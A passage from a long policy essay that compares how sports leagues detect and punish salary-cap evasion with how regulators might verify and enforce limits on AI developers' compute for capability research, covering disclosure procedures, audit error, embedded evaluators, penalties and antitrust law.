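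It turned out there had been three earlier deals. In 2020 the Clippers induced three companies that wanted the club's business to pay Leonard a total of $18 million. One was Daktronics, which was bidding to supply the scoreboard for the club's new arena. A Clippers executive told the company to pay Leonard $3 million a year for two years. When the club later decided to spend more on the scoreboard, the same executive asked Daktronics to pay Leonard more, and it agreed to another $2 million.

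The club also signed consulting contracts with all three companies. Two of the companies received $10 million each before signing their deals with Leonard. A witness told the investigators that one of the consulting contracts was a sham meant to give the company money to pay him. The investigators were still trying to confirm this when they published their findings.

Aspiration agreed to pay Leonard $7 million in cash and $5 million in shares each year. Its executives objected, and one wrote, "I have no idea why we'd do this." They changed their minds after the company's co-founder said the Clippers would raise their payments to match. Under an early draft of a contract, the club would buy environmental services from Aspiration for $7 million a year, the same amount as Leonard's cash. Steve Ballmer, the club's owner, approved the contract knowing that Aspiration had threatened to drop Leonard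 without it.

The NBA had good reason to watch the Clippers. It had fined them $250,000 in 2015 over a similar deal for another player, and had questioned them in 2019 about how they signed Leonard. That year it began requiring clubs to report any improper request from a player or his representatives. It also introduced random yearly audits of five clubs' communications, according to theScore's *NBA Board of Governors approves stricter anti-tampering measures*. With 30 clubs in the league, each had a 42 per cent chance of at least one audit over the three seasons in which the Clippers arranged these deals. A podcast exposed the deals before the league's own checks did.

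League rules required the club and Leonard, but not the companies, to cooperate with the investigators. One company refused, and another stopped cooperating partway through. Aspiration's records were available because its bankruptcy trustee handed them over. An auditor working under a voluntary agreement would have no legal power to demand records from chip suppliers and cloud companies, but a law could give a government regulator that power.

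In September 2026 the NBA fined the Clippers $30 million, took away five first-round draft picks and suspended Ballmer for a year. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also reported a $700,000 penalty for Leonard, a one-year suspension for the club's head of business operations and a six-month ban for its head of basketball. The Clippers at first rejected the findings. Less than two weeks later, Ballmer accepted the punishment and said the club had paid the fine, though he still disagreed with parts of the report, according to ABC News' *Steve Ballmer backs down on NBA punishment* (2026).

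Loyola University Chicago's *Circumventing the Salary Cap* argues that the NBA has mostly reacted to violations after they surfaced, and suggests that the league approve outside deals in advance. That would catch an overpriced endorsement submitted for approval, but not one that the club and the player hid.

### Double books

Melbourne Storm, an Australian rugby league club, kept two sets of contracts between 2006 and 2010. The set it showed the league fitted under the salary cap, while secret letters promised some players more. The club disguised part of the extra pay with false invoices from suppliers.

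The league's salary cap auditor uncovered the scheme in April 2010, reportedly after a tip from inside the club. The league first estimated the secret payments at A$1.7 million, but accountants from Deloitte later found A$3.8 million. The league took away Storm's 2007 and 2009 titles and made the team play the rest of the 2010 season for no competition points.

News Limited, which owned the club and half of the league at the time, hired Deloitte. The accountants found more than the league had found, but News Limited had an obvious interest in what they reported.

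### Sales to sister companies

Chelsea openly sold assets to its sister companies. In the 2022–23 season, it sold one of them two hotels beside its stadium for £76.5 million, which reduced its loss from about £167 million to £90 million. The following season, it sold its women's team to another for almost £200 million. Without that sale, it would have lost about £70 million instead of making a profit of £128 million.

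At the time, the Premier League let a club lose up to £105 million over three years, and its rules didn't stop a club from counting profits on such sales as long as it charged a fair price. In 2025 the American investor Alexis Ohanian paid about £20 million for roughly a tenth of the women's team, which suggests the price was not absurd. But the owners still controlled everything they had before, and Chelsea had no more income from football.

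Chelsea disclosed the sales in its published accounts. In June 2024 too few Premier League clubs voted for a proposal to ban such sales, although the league below had already closed the same loophole after clubs such as Derby County sold their stadiums to their owners. UEFA did not count Chelsea's profits from the sales, and in 2025 Chelsea agreed to pay UEFA €31 million for breaching its financial rules. The Premier League's new squad cost rule excludes such sales from the revenue used to set a club's limit.

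### Moving costs to another year

Chelsea also made expensive players look cheaper by giving them long contracts. When a club buys a player, its accounts spread the fee evenly over the length of his contract (amortisation). In January 2023 Chelsea signed Enzo Fernández for about £107 million on an eight-and-a-half-year contract, so the fee cost £12.6 million a year in the accounts instead of the £21.4 million it would have cost under a five-year contract.

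This was legal, and the club announced the length of the contract, so everyone could see it. UEFA limited the period to five years for players signed from the summer of 2023, and the Premier League did the same that December. Neither changed the treatment of existing contracts, so Chelsea kept its advantage on players it had already bought. But Chelsea will still be counting part of the fee in 2031, even if Fernández has lost form by then.

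Baseball handles delayed costs better, because its luxury tax counts each deferred payment at its value when the player earns it. In December 2023 the Dodgers signed Shohei Ohtani for $700 million over ten years, but agreed to pay $68 million of each year's $70 million ten years later, without interest. At an interest rate of 4.43 per cent, that $68 million is worth about $44 million in the year he earns it. Adding the $2 million paid that year brings Ohtani's yearly cost for tax purposes to $46 million.

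The Dodgers owe the same tax on his contract as a club that paid him $46 million a year immediately, so the delay saves them less tax than the headline salary suggests. It mainly leaves them with more cash in the meantime. The contract was public and within the rules.

### How the evasions came to light

| Case | Method | How it came to light | Legal at the time? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
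| Saracens | Owner's joint companies with players | Newspaper | No | More access for investigators |
| LA Clippers | Business partners paid a player | Podcast | No | Fine, suspensions and lost draft picks |
| Melbourne Storm | Secret second contracts | League auditor, reportedly after a tip | No | Two lost titles |
| Chelsea's asset sales | Sales to sister companies | Published accounts | Yes in England, but UEFA didn't count the profits | New revenue rule |
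| Chelsea's long contracts | Transfer fees spread over more years | Public from the start | Yes | Five-year limit |
| LA Dodgers | Delayed pay | Public from the start | Yes | No change before the labor agreement expired in December 2026 |

Leagues could see the legal methods and had to decide whether to change the rules. The illegal methods relied on contracts or companies that clubs hid from the auditors, and a routine audit doesn't seem to have exposed any of them on its own. The allegations against Manchester City began with leaked emails. Audits are much better at catching mistakes in the accounts a club hands over, like the small overspend at Williams. These are only the cases that became public, so nobody knows how much evasion has succeeded.

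### Compute disclosures

A developer could evade a compute limit in the same general ways, through outsiders, false records, sister companies or timing. Lifland (2026) writes in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that an auditor would have to verify both that the developer divides its visible compute as it claims and that it has no other compute. Formula 1's reporting group is an attempt at the second check. Saracens and the Clippers got past auditors who could check only the spending they could see.

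In November 2026 Larsen and Dean published a procedure for these disclosures, with four steps.

The developer first logs every job that runs on its chips, including the chip-hours, the type of chip, and the person or AI agent that started the job. For research, it also records the code and data. For inference, it records which model ran, how much text it processed, and whether anyone later used the results for training. It also keeps the conversation, unless it has promised the customer not to.

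In the second step, classification, the developer converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100 hours. AI systems and staff then sort the jobs into those that advance capabilities and those that don't. The developer also estimates how much compute sat idle.

Publication would follow, perhaps every two weeks. Each disclosure would give the shares of compute, explain the method, estimate the error and list any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the developer had classified as not advancing capabilities, with larger projects more likely to be chosen.

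The sample could be quite effective at catching misclassified projects. If 5 per cent of the compute in that category went on capability research, a sample of 30 would include at least one misclassified project 79 per cent of the time. Over two disclosures, the chance would rise to 95 per cent. But a reader would still have to recognise the project from its description, and many research projects are hard to classify.

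Finally, an outside auditor verifies the disclosure. Larsen and Dean want developers to publish it where false statements carry penalties. They suggest starting with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, and moving later to financial filings or a dedicated law. They expect chief executives and boards who could be liable for the figures to check them more carefully. Formula 1's signed declarations work on the same principle. But Larsen and Dean warn that executives might lie, or that employees might conspire without their leaders' knowledge.

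Larsen and Dean also show what their imaginary developer would disclose after shifting compute to other uses. Capability research falls from 64 to 19 per cent of the total, which is still above the 15 per cent ceiling. The share for serving customers rises to 51 per cent, and safety classifiers and research that doesn't advance capabilities each rise to 11 per cent.

### What a 6 per cent error would mean

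Larsen and Dean don't think the basic procedure is good enough to verify a slowdown, because a limit tight enough to restrain developers would also give them strong reasons to cheat. They estimate that additional measures could keep the error to about 6 per cent despite those incentives.

If that means 6 per cent of the reported figure, it hardly matters. A developer that reported 15 per cent might be using 15.9 per cent, which would shorten the delay by about twelve days under Gan's formula. But if it means 6 per cent of all the developer's compute, the true share could be 21 per cent, which is 40 per cent more compute for capability research than the ceiling allows.

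| Reported research share | Delay if the report is correct | True share if auditors miss 6 per cent of all compute | Delay at the true share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 7.4 months | 21% | 5.2 months |
| 9% | 10.9 months | 15% | 7.4 months |
| 5% | 15.1 months | 11% | 9.5 months |

The same error weakens a stricter ceiling more, shortening the delay by about two months at 15 per cent and by more than five months at 5 per cent.

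A regulator could allow for the error by setting the ceiling at 9 per cent, so that even a developer that hid as much as possible would stay at 15 per cent. This margin would protect the public, but it would also increase the advantage of cheating over honesty, because an honest developer would finish the takeoff three and a half months after a dishonest one. Leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so that delay could decide the race.

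The error would also make breaches hard to prove. The FIA can penalise Williams for being less than 1 per cent over the cap because it can add up invoices. If an auditor estimated that an AI developer was using 18 per cent, give or take six points, the developer could plausibly say that it was using less than 15.

Measurements that don't rely on the developer's own records could reduce the error. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured the electric current flowing into a GPU and trained a model to recognise the work that the GPU's operator had declared. The method reliably flagged unauthorised training. But it needs a trustworthy recording of permitted work for comparison and can fail without warning if that recording is corrupt, so inspectors would have to supervise the recording process. Monitoring a whole data centre would also be much harder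 than measuring one GPU, and even perfect measurements of known chips wouldn't reveal chips that inspectors didn't know about.

### Evaluators inside the company

League auditors mostly work from documents after the season is over. The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed would be inside the company while the work was going on, with much the same access as employees. They would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the safety of its training methods as well as its finished models. Amodei considers them the key to verifying any promise to slow down.

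The Clippers case shows how useful this access could be. In March 2022, a club executive texted that he had always known the environmental contract was "super shady". In another message, he mentioned "all the red flags" and said he was just doing what he was told. The NBA's investigators found these messages only after the podcast. An evaluator who worked alongside such employees every day might have heard their doubts before the club signed anything.

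Evaluation teams would need accountants and data centre engineers as well as people who test AI models, because checking billions of chip-hours takes different skills from finding dangerous behaviour in a model. Evaluators might also grow sympathetic to the company staff they work with, a familiar worry about supervisors inside banks. Rotating evaluators between companies would reduce that risk and let them compare developers' figures, as the FIA does with Formula 1 teams. Developers would probably object that evaluators could carry secrets to their rivals.

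League auditors are also backed by penalties. The FIA can punish a team that obstructs an investigation, whereas a developer that admits evaluators voluntarily can ask them to leave. Their departure would warn the public, but people still wouldn't know what the developer was doing.

Evaluators also need to be independent of the companies they check. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that AI companies' safety claims still rely entirely on their own evaluations or on outside assessors they choose. It calls for an independent body to accredit and fund assessors. The White House accord likewise leaves each company to hire its own auditor. Formula 1 teams choose their own audit firms too, but the FIA can send in another. A levy on developers, like the one that will pay for England's football regulator, could fund evaluators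 without letting the companies choose them.

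## Punishing a breach

Auditors deter cheating only if something unpleasant happens to the cheats they catch. A competitor that cares only about its expected winnings will obey a spending limit if

chance of detection × penalty > gain from cheating

In the example of three clubs under a £10 million cap, a club that secretly breaks the cap gains about £5.1 million. To deter this, the penalty has to exceed about £10.3 million if the league catches half of all cheats, or £51 million, more than half the value of the prize, if it catches one in ten.

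This assumes that a cheating club keeps whatever it wins. If the league can instead catch and disqualify the club before awarding the prize, the club wins nothing and has still spent its money. A one-in-nine chance of being caught in time is then enough to deter it, even without a fine.

Delay also weakens fines. An owner who can earn 10 per cent a year elsewhere would be nearly indifferent between paying £10.3 million now and £27 million in ten years. The managers who broke the rules may have left by then.

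### Red Bull's overspend

Formula 1's first serious cost cap case concerned 2021, the cap's first year. Red Bull reported £114.3 million in costs that counted towards the £118 million cap. The FIA's reviewers found that the team had wrongly left out or adjusted another £5.6 million, according to the settlement reproduced in Autosport's *Full FIA report on Red Bull F1 cost cap breach and penalty*. The mistakes fell into 13 categories, including catering, travel, apprenticeship levies and the use of spare parts. Correcting them put Red Bull £1,864,000, or 1.6 per cent, over the cap.

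More than three quarters of that excess came from a tax credit that Red Bull had treated incorrectly in its accounts. The FIA accepted that with the correct treatment, Red Bull would have been only £432,652, or 0.37 per cent, over the cap. But the official overspend stayed at 1.6 per cent.

Red Bull at first fiercely denied breaking the cap, as *Red Bull handed $7m fine, aero testing reduction for cost cap breach* recounts, but it settled in October 2022. The FIA was willing to settle because the overspend was well below the 5 per cent limit for a minor breach, the rules were new and complicated, and it had no evidence of bad faith. Red Bull gave up its right to appeal but avoided the risk of a harsher punishment, BreakingNews.ie reported.

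The team paid a $7 million fine and the cost of preparing the settlement. It also lost 10 per cent of its aerodynamic testing allowance for 12 months. The cut applied to its existing allowance, so a champion's allowance would fall from 70 per cent of the standard amount to 63 per cent. Under the current limits, that would limit a champion to simulating 1,260 new shapes per testing period instead of 1,400.

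Red Bull's fine was about three times its official overspend, and about fourteen times the smaller figure. In the three-club example, the cheat exceeds the cap by £12.4 million, and a fine of three times that amount would deter it even if the league caught only one cheat in seven. But a rich team at the cap already has more money than it may spend on its car. Red Bull's fine didn't count towards the cap, so it reduced the team's profit without slowing the car.

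Before the settlement, McLaren's chief executive, Zak Brown, wrote to the FIA that overspending was cheating. He wanted the FIA to deduct twice the overspend from the offender's next cap and cut its testing by 20 per cent. Ferrari's Laurent Mekies complained after the settlement that Red Bull could spend the money it saved on testing elsewhere, such as on making the car lighter. Red Bull's team principal, Christian Horner, thought the settlement's testing cut was very harsh and said it would cost between a quarter and half a second a lap.

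The cut in Red Bull's testing had no visible effect on the next season's results, when the team won 21 of the 22 races. Red Bull had done much of the work on that car before the cut began. It fell to third in the teams' championship in 2024, and the lost testing may have contributed, since the cut covered most of the period in which teams designed their 2024 cars. But its rivals had also improved, and Sports Illustrated (2022) pointed out that Red Bull already had less wind tunnel time than any other team because it was winning.

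Max Verstappen kept the 2021 drivers' title, which he had won at the last race, finishing the season eight points ahead. He had also won the 2022 title by the time of the settlement.

### Points deductions in the Premier League

Football leagues can impose a much more direct handicap by taking away points. *Setting Sail*, by Figueiredo (2026), reviews how the Premier League's independent commissions set their deductions.

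Everton exceeded its permitted losses by £19.5 million over a period ending in the 2021–22 season. In November 2023 a commission deducted 10 points. An appeal board accepted two of Everton's nine arguments and reduced the deduction to six points. It held that the commission was wrong to find Everton "less than frank" about debt connected with its new stadium, and wrong to ignore benchmarks such as the guidelines of the English Football League, which runs the three divisions below the Premier League. But it agreed that a fine, a transfer ban or a suspended penalty would not be enough.

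The timing mattered more to Everton than the size of the deduction. Everton finished four points above relegated Burnley in 2021–22 and two points above relegated Leicester in 2022–23, so losing six points would have relegated it in either season. The league deducted the points in 2023–24, when Everton still stayed up comfortably.

Later commissions developed a rough scale of penalties. They deducted a fixed number of points for any breach, added more for a larger overspend, and then adjusted the total for the club's conduct. Nottingham Forest had exceeded its £61 million threshold by £34.5 million. The league asked for eight points, but Forest had admitted the breach, and the commission deducted four. Forest appealed and lost. Everton lost two more points for a second overspend of £16.6 million. The league had argued for a starting point of five, but the commission took into account that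 Everton had already lost points for some of the same seasons and had admitted the breach early.

Forest's overspend was much larger than the one in Everton's first case, but Forest lost fewer points. A tariff makes such differences easier to predict and to defend on appeal. Under the Premier League's new squad cost rule, the published penalty for exceeding the upper limit is six points, plus one for every £6.5 million beyond it.

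The drawback of a known penalty is that a competitor can calculate whether a breach is worth it. A club that expects signing a £20 million striker to earn it ten more points might reasonably accept a nine-point deduction. The penalty then works like a luxury tax, unless it rises faster than the benefit of cheating.

These cases were fairly quick. The league charged Forest and Everton in January 2024, and commissions had ruled on both by early April. Both clubs had submitted accounts showing the overspend and had admitted it, so the commissions mainly had to decide the penalty.

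Leicester used a different defence after exceeding its limit by £24.4 million over the three years to June 2023. It argued that, having been relegated, it had already left the Premier League when its accounting year ended on 30 June. An appeal board agreed in September 2024 that the rules as written gave the league no power over the club, so the league never punished that overspend.

But Leicester had only delayed a penalty. The Premier League brought a new case covering the next three-year period, and in February 2026 a commission took six points from the club, by then back in the second division. Leicester dropped to the third division that spring. By August the club was up for sale (Roberts, 2026, *EFL heavyweights put up for sale on eve of new season*).

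A compute limit could fail in the same way if it applied only to companies that met some definition on the last day of the year. A developer might move its research to a sister company, or to another country, the day before. The law would need to cover whoever controlled the compute when the breach happened.

### Settlements with UEFA

UEFA settles most of its financial cases. In 2025 it settled with several clubs, including Chelsea and Barcelona. Chelsea agreed to pay €31 million immediately and up to €60 million more if it missed financial targets over the next four years. Barcelona agreed to pay €15 million, with another €45 million at risk.

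Chelsea's immediate payment was about a quarter of what it had spent on Enzo Fernández, so it was unlikely to deter the club by itself. The conditional part of the fine is a stronger deterrent because it gives the club a reason to comply in later years. UEFA also restricted Chelsea's right to register new players for its competitions, a penalty that a rich owner can't avoid by paying.

A settlement avoids a trial, but its terms depend on what the regulator knows at the time. Manchester City settled with UEFA in 2014. The club accepted limits on its squad and transfer spending, as well as a €60 million penalty, €40 million of which it could recover by meeting conditions. Four years later, leaked emails suggested that UEFA had negotiated on the basis of misleading accounts.

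### Manchester City's two cases

In February 2020 UEFA banned Manchester City from its competitions for two years and fined it €30 million. It had concluded that the club passed off money from its owner, Sheikh Mansour of Abu Dhabi, as sponsorship income. City appealed to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, which lifted the ban in July and cut the fine to €10 million. The remaining fine was for City's failure to cooperate with UEFA's investigation. The court found that UEFA had not proved some of the allegations and had brought others after the five-year limit in its own rules.

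The appeal took only five months but left much of the underlying question unanswered. City's only penalty for obstructing the investigation was a €10 million fine, which left the club better off if cooperating would have led to a two-year ban.

The Premier League had started its own investigation in December 2018 and brought charges in February 2023. *In the Matter of Premier League Section W Proceedings* (McPherson, Parker and Stern, 2026), written by the commission that heard the charges, describes the scale of the case. The parties searched many millions of documents. Thirty witnesses gave statements, as did experts on subjects from accounting standards to the politics of Abu Dhabi. The hearing took 42 days and ended in December 2024. The commission then took another 21 months to write its decision, a delay it called "regrettable".

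The commission upheld every financial charge and three of the four alleged failures to cooperate. According to the Premier League, it found that Manchester City had used sham contracts to inflate its revenue and reduce its costs by more than £900 million between 2009 and 2018. Sponsors paid only part of their fees, and the owner's investment company secretly paid the rest. Without these contracts, the club would have far exceeded both the Premier League's and UEFA's spending limits. The Express Tribune's *Premier League confirms Man City guilty of serious financial breaches* (2026) adds that the commission found some of City's witnesses had knowingly given false evidence.

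City denies wrongdoing. It argues that the full 958-page decision shows that the Abu Dhabi government supplied part of the sponsorship money and that the rules allowed this, according to Hits Radio's *Premier League confirms Manchester City financial rule breach appeal will be heard*.

Manchester City has not yet been penalised. The Premier League's *Independent Commission's full decision on Manchester City* (2026), published on 6 December, says that an appeal board will hear the club's appeal shortly and should rule in the new year. If the appeal fails, the commission will hold a separate hearing on the penalty, which could be anything from a fine to expulsion. City could appeal against the penalty too, so the case may outlast the season (Gallagher, 2026, *Manchester City appeal expected in December*).

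City won three league titles in the nine seasons covered by the findings. It won five more after the investigation began, and the Champions League in 2023, four months after the charges. A league can take back a trophy, since Melbourne Storm lost its titles for cheating. But City has already received the prize money and gained the sponsors and supporters that came with winning, and some of that income paid for later teams.

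The tariff from the smaller cases would not work here. Figueiredo calculates that at Everton's rate of about one point per £3.25 million, £900 million would mean a deduction of about 277 points for City, more than a club could win in two perfect seasons. Expulsion would be simpler, but the league would lose one of its most popular clubs. A government might face a similar choice over an AI developer whose models its army and hospitals used.

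Rival clubs may also seek compensation from City, according to *Manchester City charge leak raises prospect of years of appeals* (Brown, 2026). Such claims could increase the cost of cheating without any decision by the league. But a rival would have to prove what it lost, and a club that finished second or fifth behind City ten years ago would have to show how that season would have gone if City had followed the rules.

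The Premier League might not have done better by moving faster. The Court of Arbitration for Sport ruled quickly, with less evidence, and Manchester City kept its place in Europe. A club that fights every point and has much to hide can make a regulator choose between a quick case it may lose and a thorough one that ends years too late.

### Fines for AI developers

No law in force limits how much compute a developer may use for research. The fines for other offences in existing AI laws give some idea of what legislators have been willing to impose.

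The European Union can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of annual revenue, which for Anthropic would be about $1.4 billion at its second-quarter rate. That is eleven days' revenue, or less than two weeks of the company's compute spending at its third-quarter rate. If the European Commission caught half of all breaches, the fine would deter only those worth less than about $700 million to the company.

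California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is too small to affect a frontier developer's decisions. New York's law will allow $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Both laws mostly punish failures to publish or report required information. A small fine may be enough for that, because the company is also embarrassed, but neither law's fines would restrain a company that thought it could win the race.

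A fine based on the size of the breach would be better than one based on revenue. If a developer that spends $40 billion a year on compute secretly used another 6 per cent of it for capability research, the misused compute would be worth $2.4 billion. A fine of three times that amount, roughly the ratio in Red Bull's case, would be $7.2 billion, about five times the $1.4 billion European fine.

Even this has the weakness that Red Bull's rivals complained about. Investors have covered enormous losses at AI companies in the hope of much larger returns later. They might treat a $7 billion fine as one more cost and let the developer keep training at the same speed.

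### Taking compute away

The AI equivalent of Red Bull's testing cut would be a smaller compute allowance for capability research. It would take away what the developer cheated to get. Customers would hardly notice, because the developer could use the freed compute to serve them. It would also slow the race a little, which a fine doesn't do.

Gan's formula for the takeoff gives an idea of how large the cut would have to be. If capability research is capped at 15 per cent of compute, and a developer secretly uses 21 per cent in the first year before returning to 15 per cent, it finishes the takeoff about three weeks early.

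| Penalty in the second year | Allowance for capability research | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent cut, like Red Bull's | 13.5% | Takes back a little over half the extra research |
| 17 per cent cut | 12.4% | Takes back all of it |
| 33 per cent cut | 10% | Deters cheating if the regulator catches half of all cheats |
| 60 per cent cut | 6% | Deters cheating if the regulator catches a quarter |

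Cuts of this size seem feasible, and their effect, unlike a fine's, doesn't depend on how much money the developer's investors have. A cut of a third is far harsher than any Formula 1 has made to a team's testing, but the offence would also be more serious.

But the calculation assumes that the regulator imposes the cut as soon as the first year ends. Red Bull's settlement came almost ten months after the end of the year in which it overspent. With the same delay, the developer would be less than three months from the end of the takeoff, and the regulator would have to stop the developer's capability research completely for about seven weeks to have the same effect as a one-third cut. The Premier League took 43 months to reach a verdict after charging City, which is longer than the entire 25-month takeoff in Gan's example.

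So a regulator enforcing a compute limit would need the power to act before a final judgment. With good evidence, it could lower a developer's allowance at once and hold the full hearing afterwards. If the developer won, the regulator would compensate it in money. Giving it extra compute later would be a mistake, because that would speed up research in the more dangerous part of the takeoff. The Spanish authorities, by contrast, let Dani Olmo keep playing while his club appealed.

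Acting first is unfair to a developer that turns out to be innocent, and an official could use the power to harm a company the government disliked. To limit the damage, the rules could require an independent judge to confirm the cut within a few days, and could end the cut after two months unless the regulator had brought a full case. The regulator could also settle with a developer that admitted a small breach early, giving it a lighter cut, as Forest and Red Bull got lighter penalties. That would free the regulator's lawyers to work on cases against companies that fought.

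Mekies's objection to Red Bull's penalty would still apply, because a developer with less compute for research could assign its staff to finding better algorithms, many of which take little compute to discover. A company that had cheated on a 15 per cent ceiling might also cheat on a 10 per cent one, so auditors would have to watch it more closely while the penalty lasted.

### If the winner pulls away for good

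Penalties in sport work partly because the competition continues. A club that loses one season can win the next, and a club that cheated still needs the league afterwards. Penalties on AI companies would lose most of their effect if the first company to automate AI research gained a lead that nobody could close.

Suppose winning the race is worth $1 trillion. In Gan's fitted numbers, a year's lead adds 22 percentage points to a company's chance of winning. A developer that used 21 per cent throughout the takeoff instead of 15 would gain 2.2 months. If every month of lead counts about equally, that would add about four percentage points, worth $40 billion. At even odds of detection, the fine would have to exceed $80 billion to deter the breach, nearly 60 times the $1.4 billion that Anthropic could face in Europe. A larger prize or a lower chance of detection could easily push the necessary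 fine above everything the company owned, and then no fine would be enough to deter it.

A regulator might still take away what a developer gained by cheating. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo storage company, delete face recognition models it had trained on customers' pictures without proper consent. Deleting a frontier model would be the closest equivalent to stripping a team of its title. But the developer's staff would still know how they had built the model and could build it again faster. If the developer had already used the model to help design its successor, the regulator would have to order the successor deleted too.

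Penalties for individuals are harder to treat as a business expense. The NBA suspended the Clippers' owner for a year, and a law could send executives to prison for signing a false compute disclosure. The threat of prison would probably deter many of the engineers and accountants a secret project needs, or give them a reason to report it. It might not deter a chief executive who expected to control the most capable AI and could hope that a government eager to use it would drop the case.

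A regulator also can't penalize a developer whose model has already caused a catastrophe, so the threat of later punishment is nearly worthless in the last part of the race. The one-in-nine result from the three-club example is more useful there than any fine, because it shows that a modest chance of getting caught is enough if the regulator can stop the cheat before it wins. That requires inspectors who can detect a breach within weeks, and an official with the legal authority and practical means to shut off a developer's research chips while guilt is still in dispute.

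## Making the limit stand up in court

Rivals that agree to spend less can end up in court even if they all keep to the agreement. Competition law (antitrust in the US) generally requires companies to decide separately what to buy, make and charge. Several limits in sport have been overturned partly for this reason, and the same law makes it risky for AI developers to agree among themselves to slow down.

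### Why an agreement to spend less is suspect

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) explains that courts judge such agreements in one of two ways. Agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output are normally illegal per se, meaning that courts condemn them automatically, whatever good they might do. Courts judge most others under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms.

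A salary cap is an agreement among buyers on the most they will pay. In the earlier three-club example, a £10 million cap doubled the clubs' expected profits, and all of that gain came from the players. Owners usually argue that a league with closer competition and more solvent clubs earns more for everyone, but players benefit only if they are sure of a share. That is one reason the unions in American football and ice hockey bargained for a fixed percentage of league revenue.

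Leagues do get some leeway, because nobody can sell a championship without agreeing on rules with rivals. This is why the US Supreme Court applied the rule of reason in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about limits on televised football set by the National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which runs most American college sport. The Court still struck down the limits.

### How American leagues protect their caps

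Professional leagues have a much better defence in labour law. Courts exempt the results of genuine collective bargaining from antitrust law, because a union couldn't bargain over pay for a whole industry if every deal it reached with employers were an illegal conspiracy.

In *Mackey v. NFL* (1976), a federal appeals court held that a rule is exempt only if it mainly affects the parties to the bargaining, concerns wages, hours or working conditions, and comes out of genuine bargaining. The case concerned the NFL's Rozelle Rule, under which a club that signed a player whose contract had ended had to compensate his old club. If the two clubs couldn't agree, the league's commissioner, Pete Rozelle, decided which players or draft picks the new club owed. Few clubs would sign anyone on those terms, which kept pay down. The NFL had imposed the rule in 1963 and never really bargained over it, so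 the exemption didn't apply, and the court found the rule unreasonable.

The Supreme Court widened the exemption in *Brown v. Pro Football* (1996). The NFL wanted to pay practice players a fixed $1,000 a week, while the union wanted each player to negotiate his own pay. Talks broke down in 1989, and the league imposed its plan. A jury awarded the players more than $30 million in damages, but the Supreme Court sided with the league. It ruled that employers who bargain in good faith until talks are deadlocked may jointly impose their last offer.

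A union can therefore protect a cap that its members never accepted, and players sometimes do better in court without a union. NFL players gave up their union's bargaining role in 1989, sued as individuals and won. The settlement that followed gave them free agency and led to the salary cap that began in 1994.

The baseball owners who locked out their players in December 2026 could try to use the *Brown* rule if talks reach a genuine deadlock. Baseball owners imposed a cap during a strike in December 1994, but withdrew it within two months under pressure from federal labour officials. A judge then ordered them to restore other pay rules they had changed.

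### College sport without a union

College athletes have no union contract, so the NCAA has had to defend its limits on their pay under ordinary antitrust law. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), it argued that fans value college sport because the players are amateurs. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld an order against the NCAA's limits on education-related benefits, such as computers, paid internships and academic awards of up to $5,980 a year. The Court did not review the NCAA's other pay limits because the athletes had not appealed over them.

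More lawsuits followed, and in June 2025 a judge approved a settlement of the largest, *House v. NCAA*. Former athletes were to get about $2.8 billion over ten years. Colleges could also pay current athletes directly, up to a hard cap of about $20.5 million per college in the first year. The cap was 22 per cent of the biggest sporting colleges' average income from broadcasting, tickets and sponsorship. A clearing house was to check that athletes' outside deals worth more than $600 had a real business purpose. A check like this might have caught the Clippers' payments to Kawhi Leonard.

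The settlement protects this cap less securely than a union contract would. It resolves claims by the athletes it covers, but doesn't change antitrust law for anyone else. Within days, eight women appealed against the back pay because most of it would go to men. Other athletes have challenged different rules one at a time. Vanderbilt quarterback Diego Pavia won an order in December 2024 that let him play another season after the NCAA counted his junior college years against his eligibility. The colleges have asked Congress for an antitrust exemption, but in December 2025 House leaders called off a vote on one.

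### Limits that fell in England and at FIFA

Clubs in England's third and fourth divisions, League One and League Two, voted in August 2020 for hard caps of £2.5 million and £1.5 million on yearly squad pay. The players' union objected that the league had bypassed the committee in which clubs and players are supposed to agree on such changes. An arbitration panel ruled for the union on that ground in February 2021, without finding that the caps were too low or that hard caps are unlawful. The league then went back to its older ratio caps.

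Manchester City challenged the Premier League's rules on sponsorship by companies linked to clubs' owners. In 2024 a tribunal accepted that the league had a legitimate reason to check whether such deals were at fair market value, but it found the rules unlawful in several respects. One was that they left out loans from owners. If an owner lends a club £200 million without interest when a bank would charge 6 per cent, the club saves £12 million a year, none of which counted as help from the owner under the rules. Another was that a club couldn't see the deals the league used for comparison until after the league had decided.

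The clubs approved new rules in November 2024 by 16 votes to 4. The following February, the tribunal held that the old rules, in force since 2021, had been void from the start. City challenged the new rules too, then settled in September 2025 and accepted them as valid.

An auditor of AI developers would face the same difficulty over evidence. If a regulator reclassified a developer's project as capability research because a rival's similar projects were classified that way, the developer could reasonably ask to see the rival's projects, and the rival would object. Courts often handle this by showing confidential evidence only to outside lawyers and experts. Regulators would be wise to write that arrangement into the rules before the first dispute.

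FIFA, which governs world football, tried to limit what agents charge. From October 2023, an agent acting for a player could take at most 5 per cent of the first $200,000 of the player's yearly pay and 3 per cent of the rest, or $64,000 for a player earning $2 million. The Court of Arbitration for Sport had upheld the cap in July, but a German court had already blocked it in Germany, and in November a tribunal in England found that it would breach UK competition law. Clubs pay many of these fees, so a cap set by football's associations looks a lot like buyers fixing a price. In December 2023, FIFA suspended the cap worldwide until the European Court of Justice had considered it.

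### What European law requires of a rule

European law allows two defences of a rule that restricts competition. The first is that the rule has a legitimate aim in the public interest, is genuinely necessary for that aim, and restricts competition no more than the aim requires. The European Court of Justice accepted in 2006 that anti-doping rules can qualify. The second defence is harder, because the rule-maker must prove that the rule creates real economic benefits, that consumers get a fair share of them, that the restriction is indispensable, and that enough competition survives.

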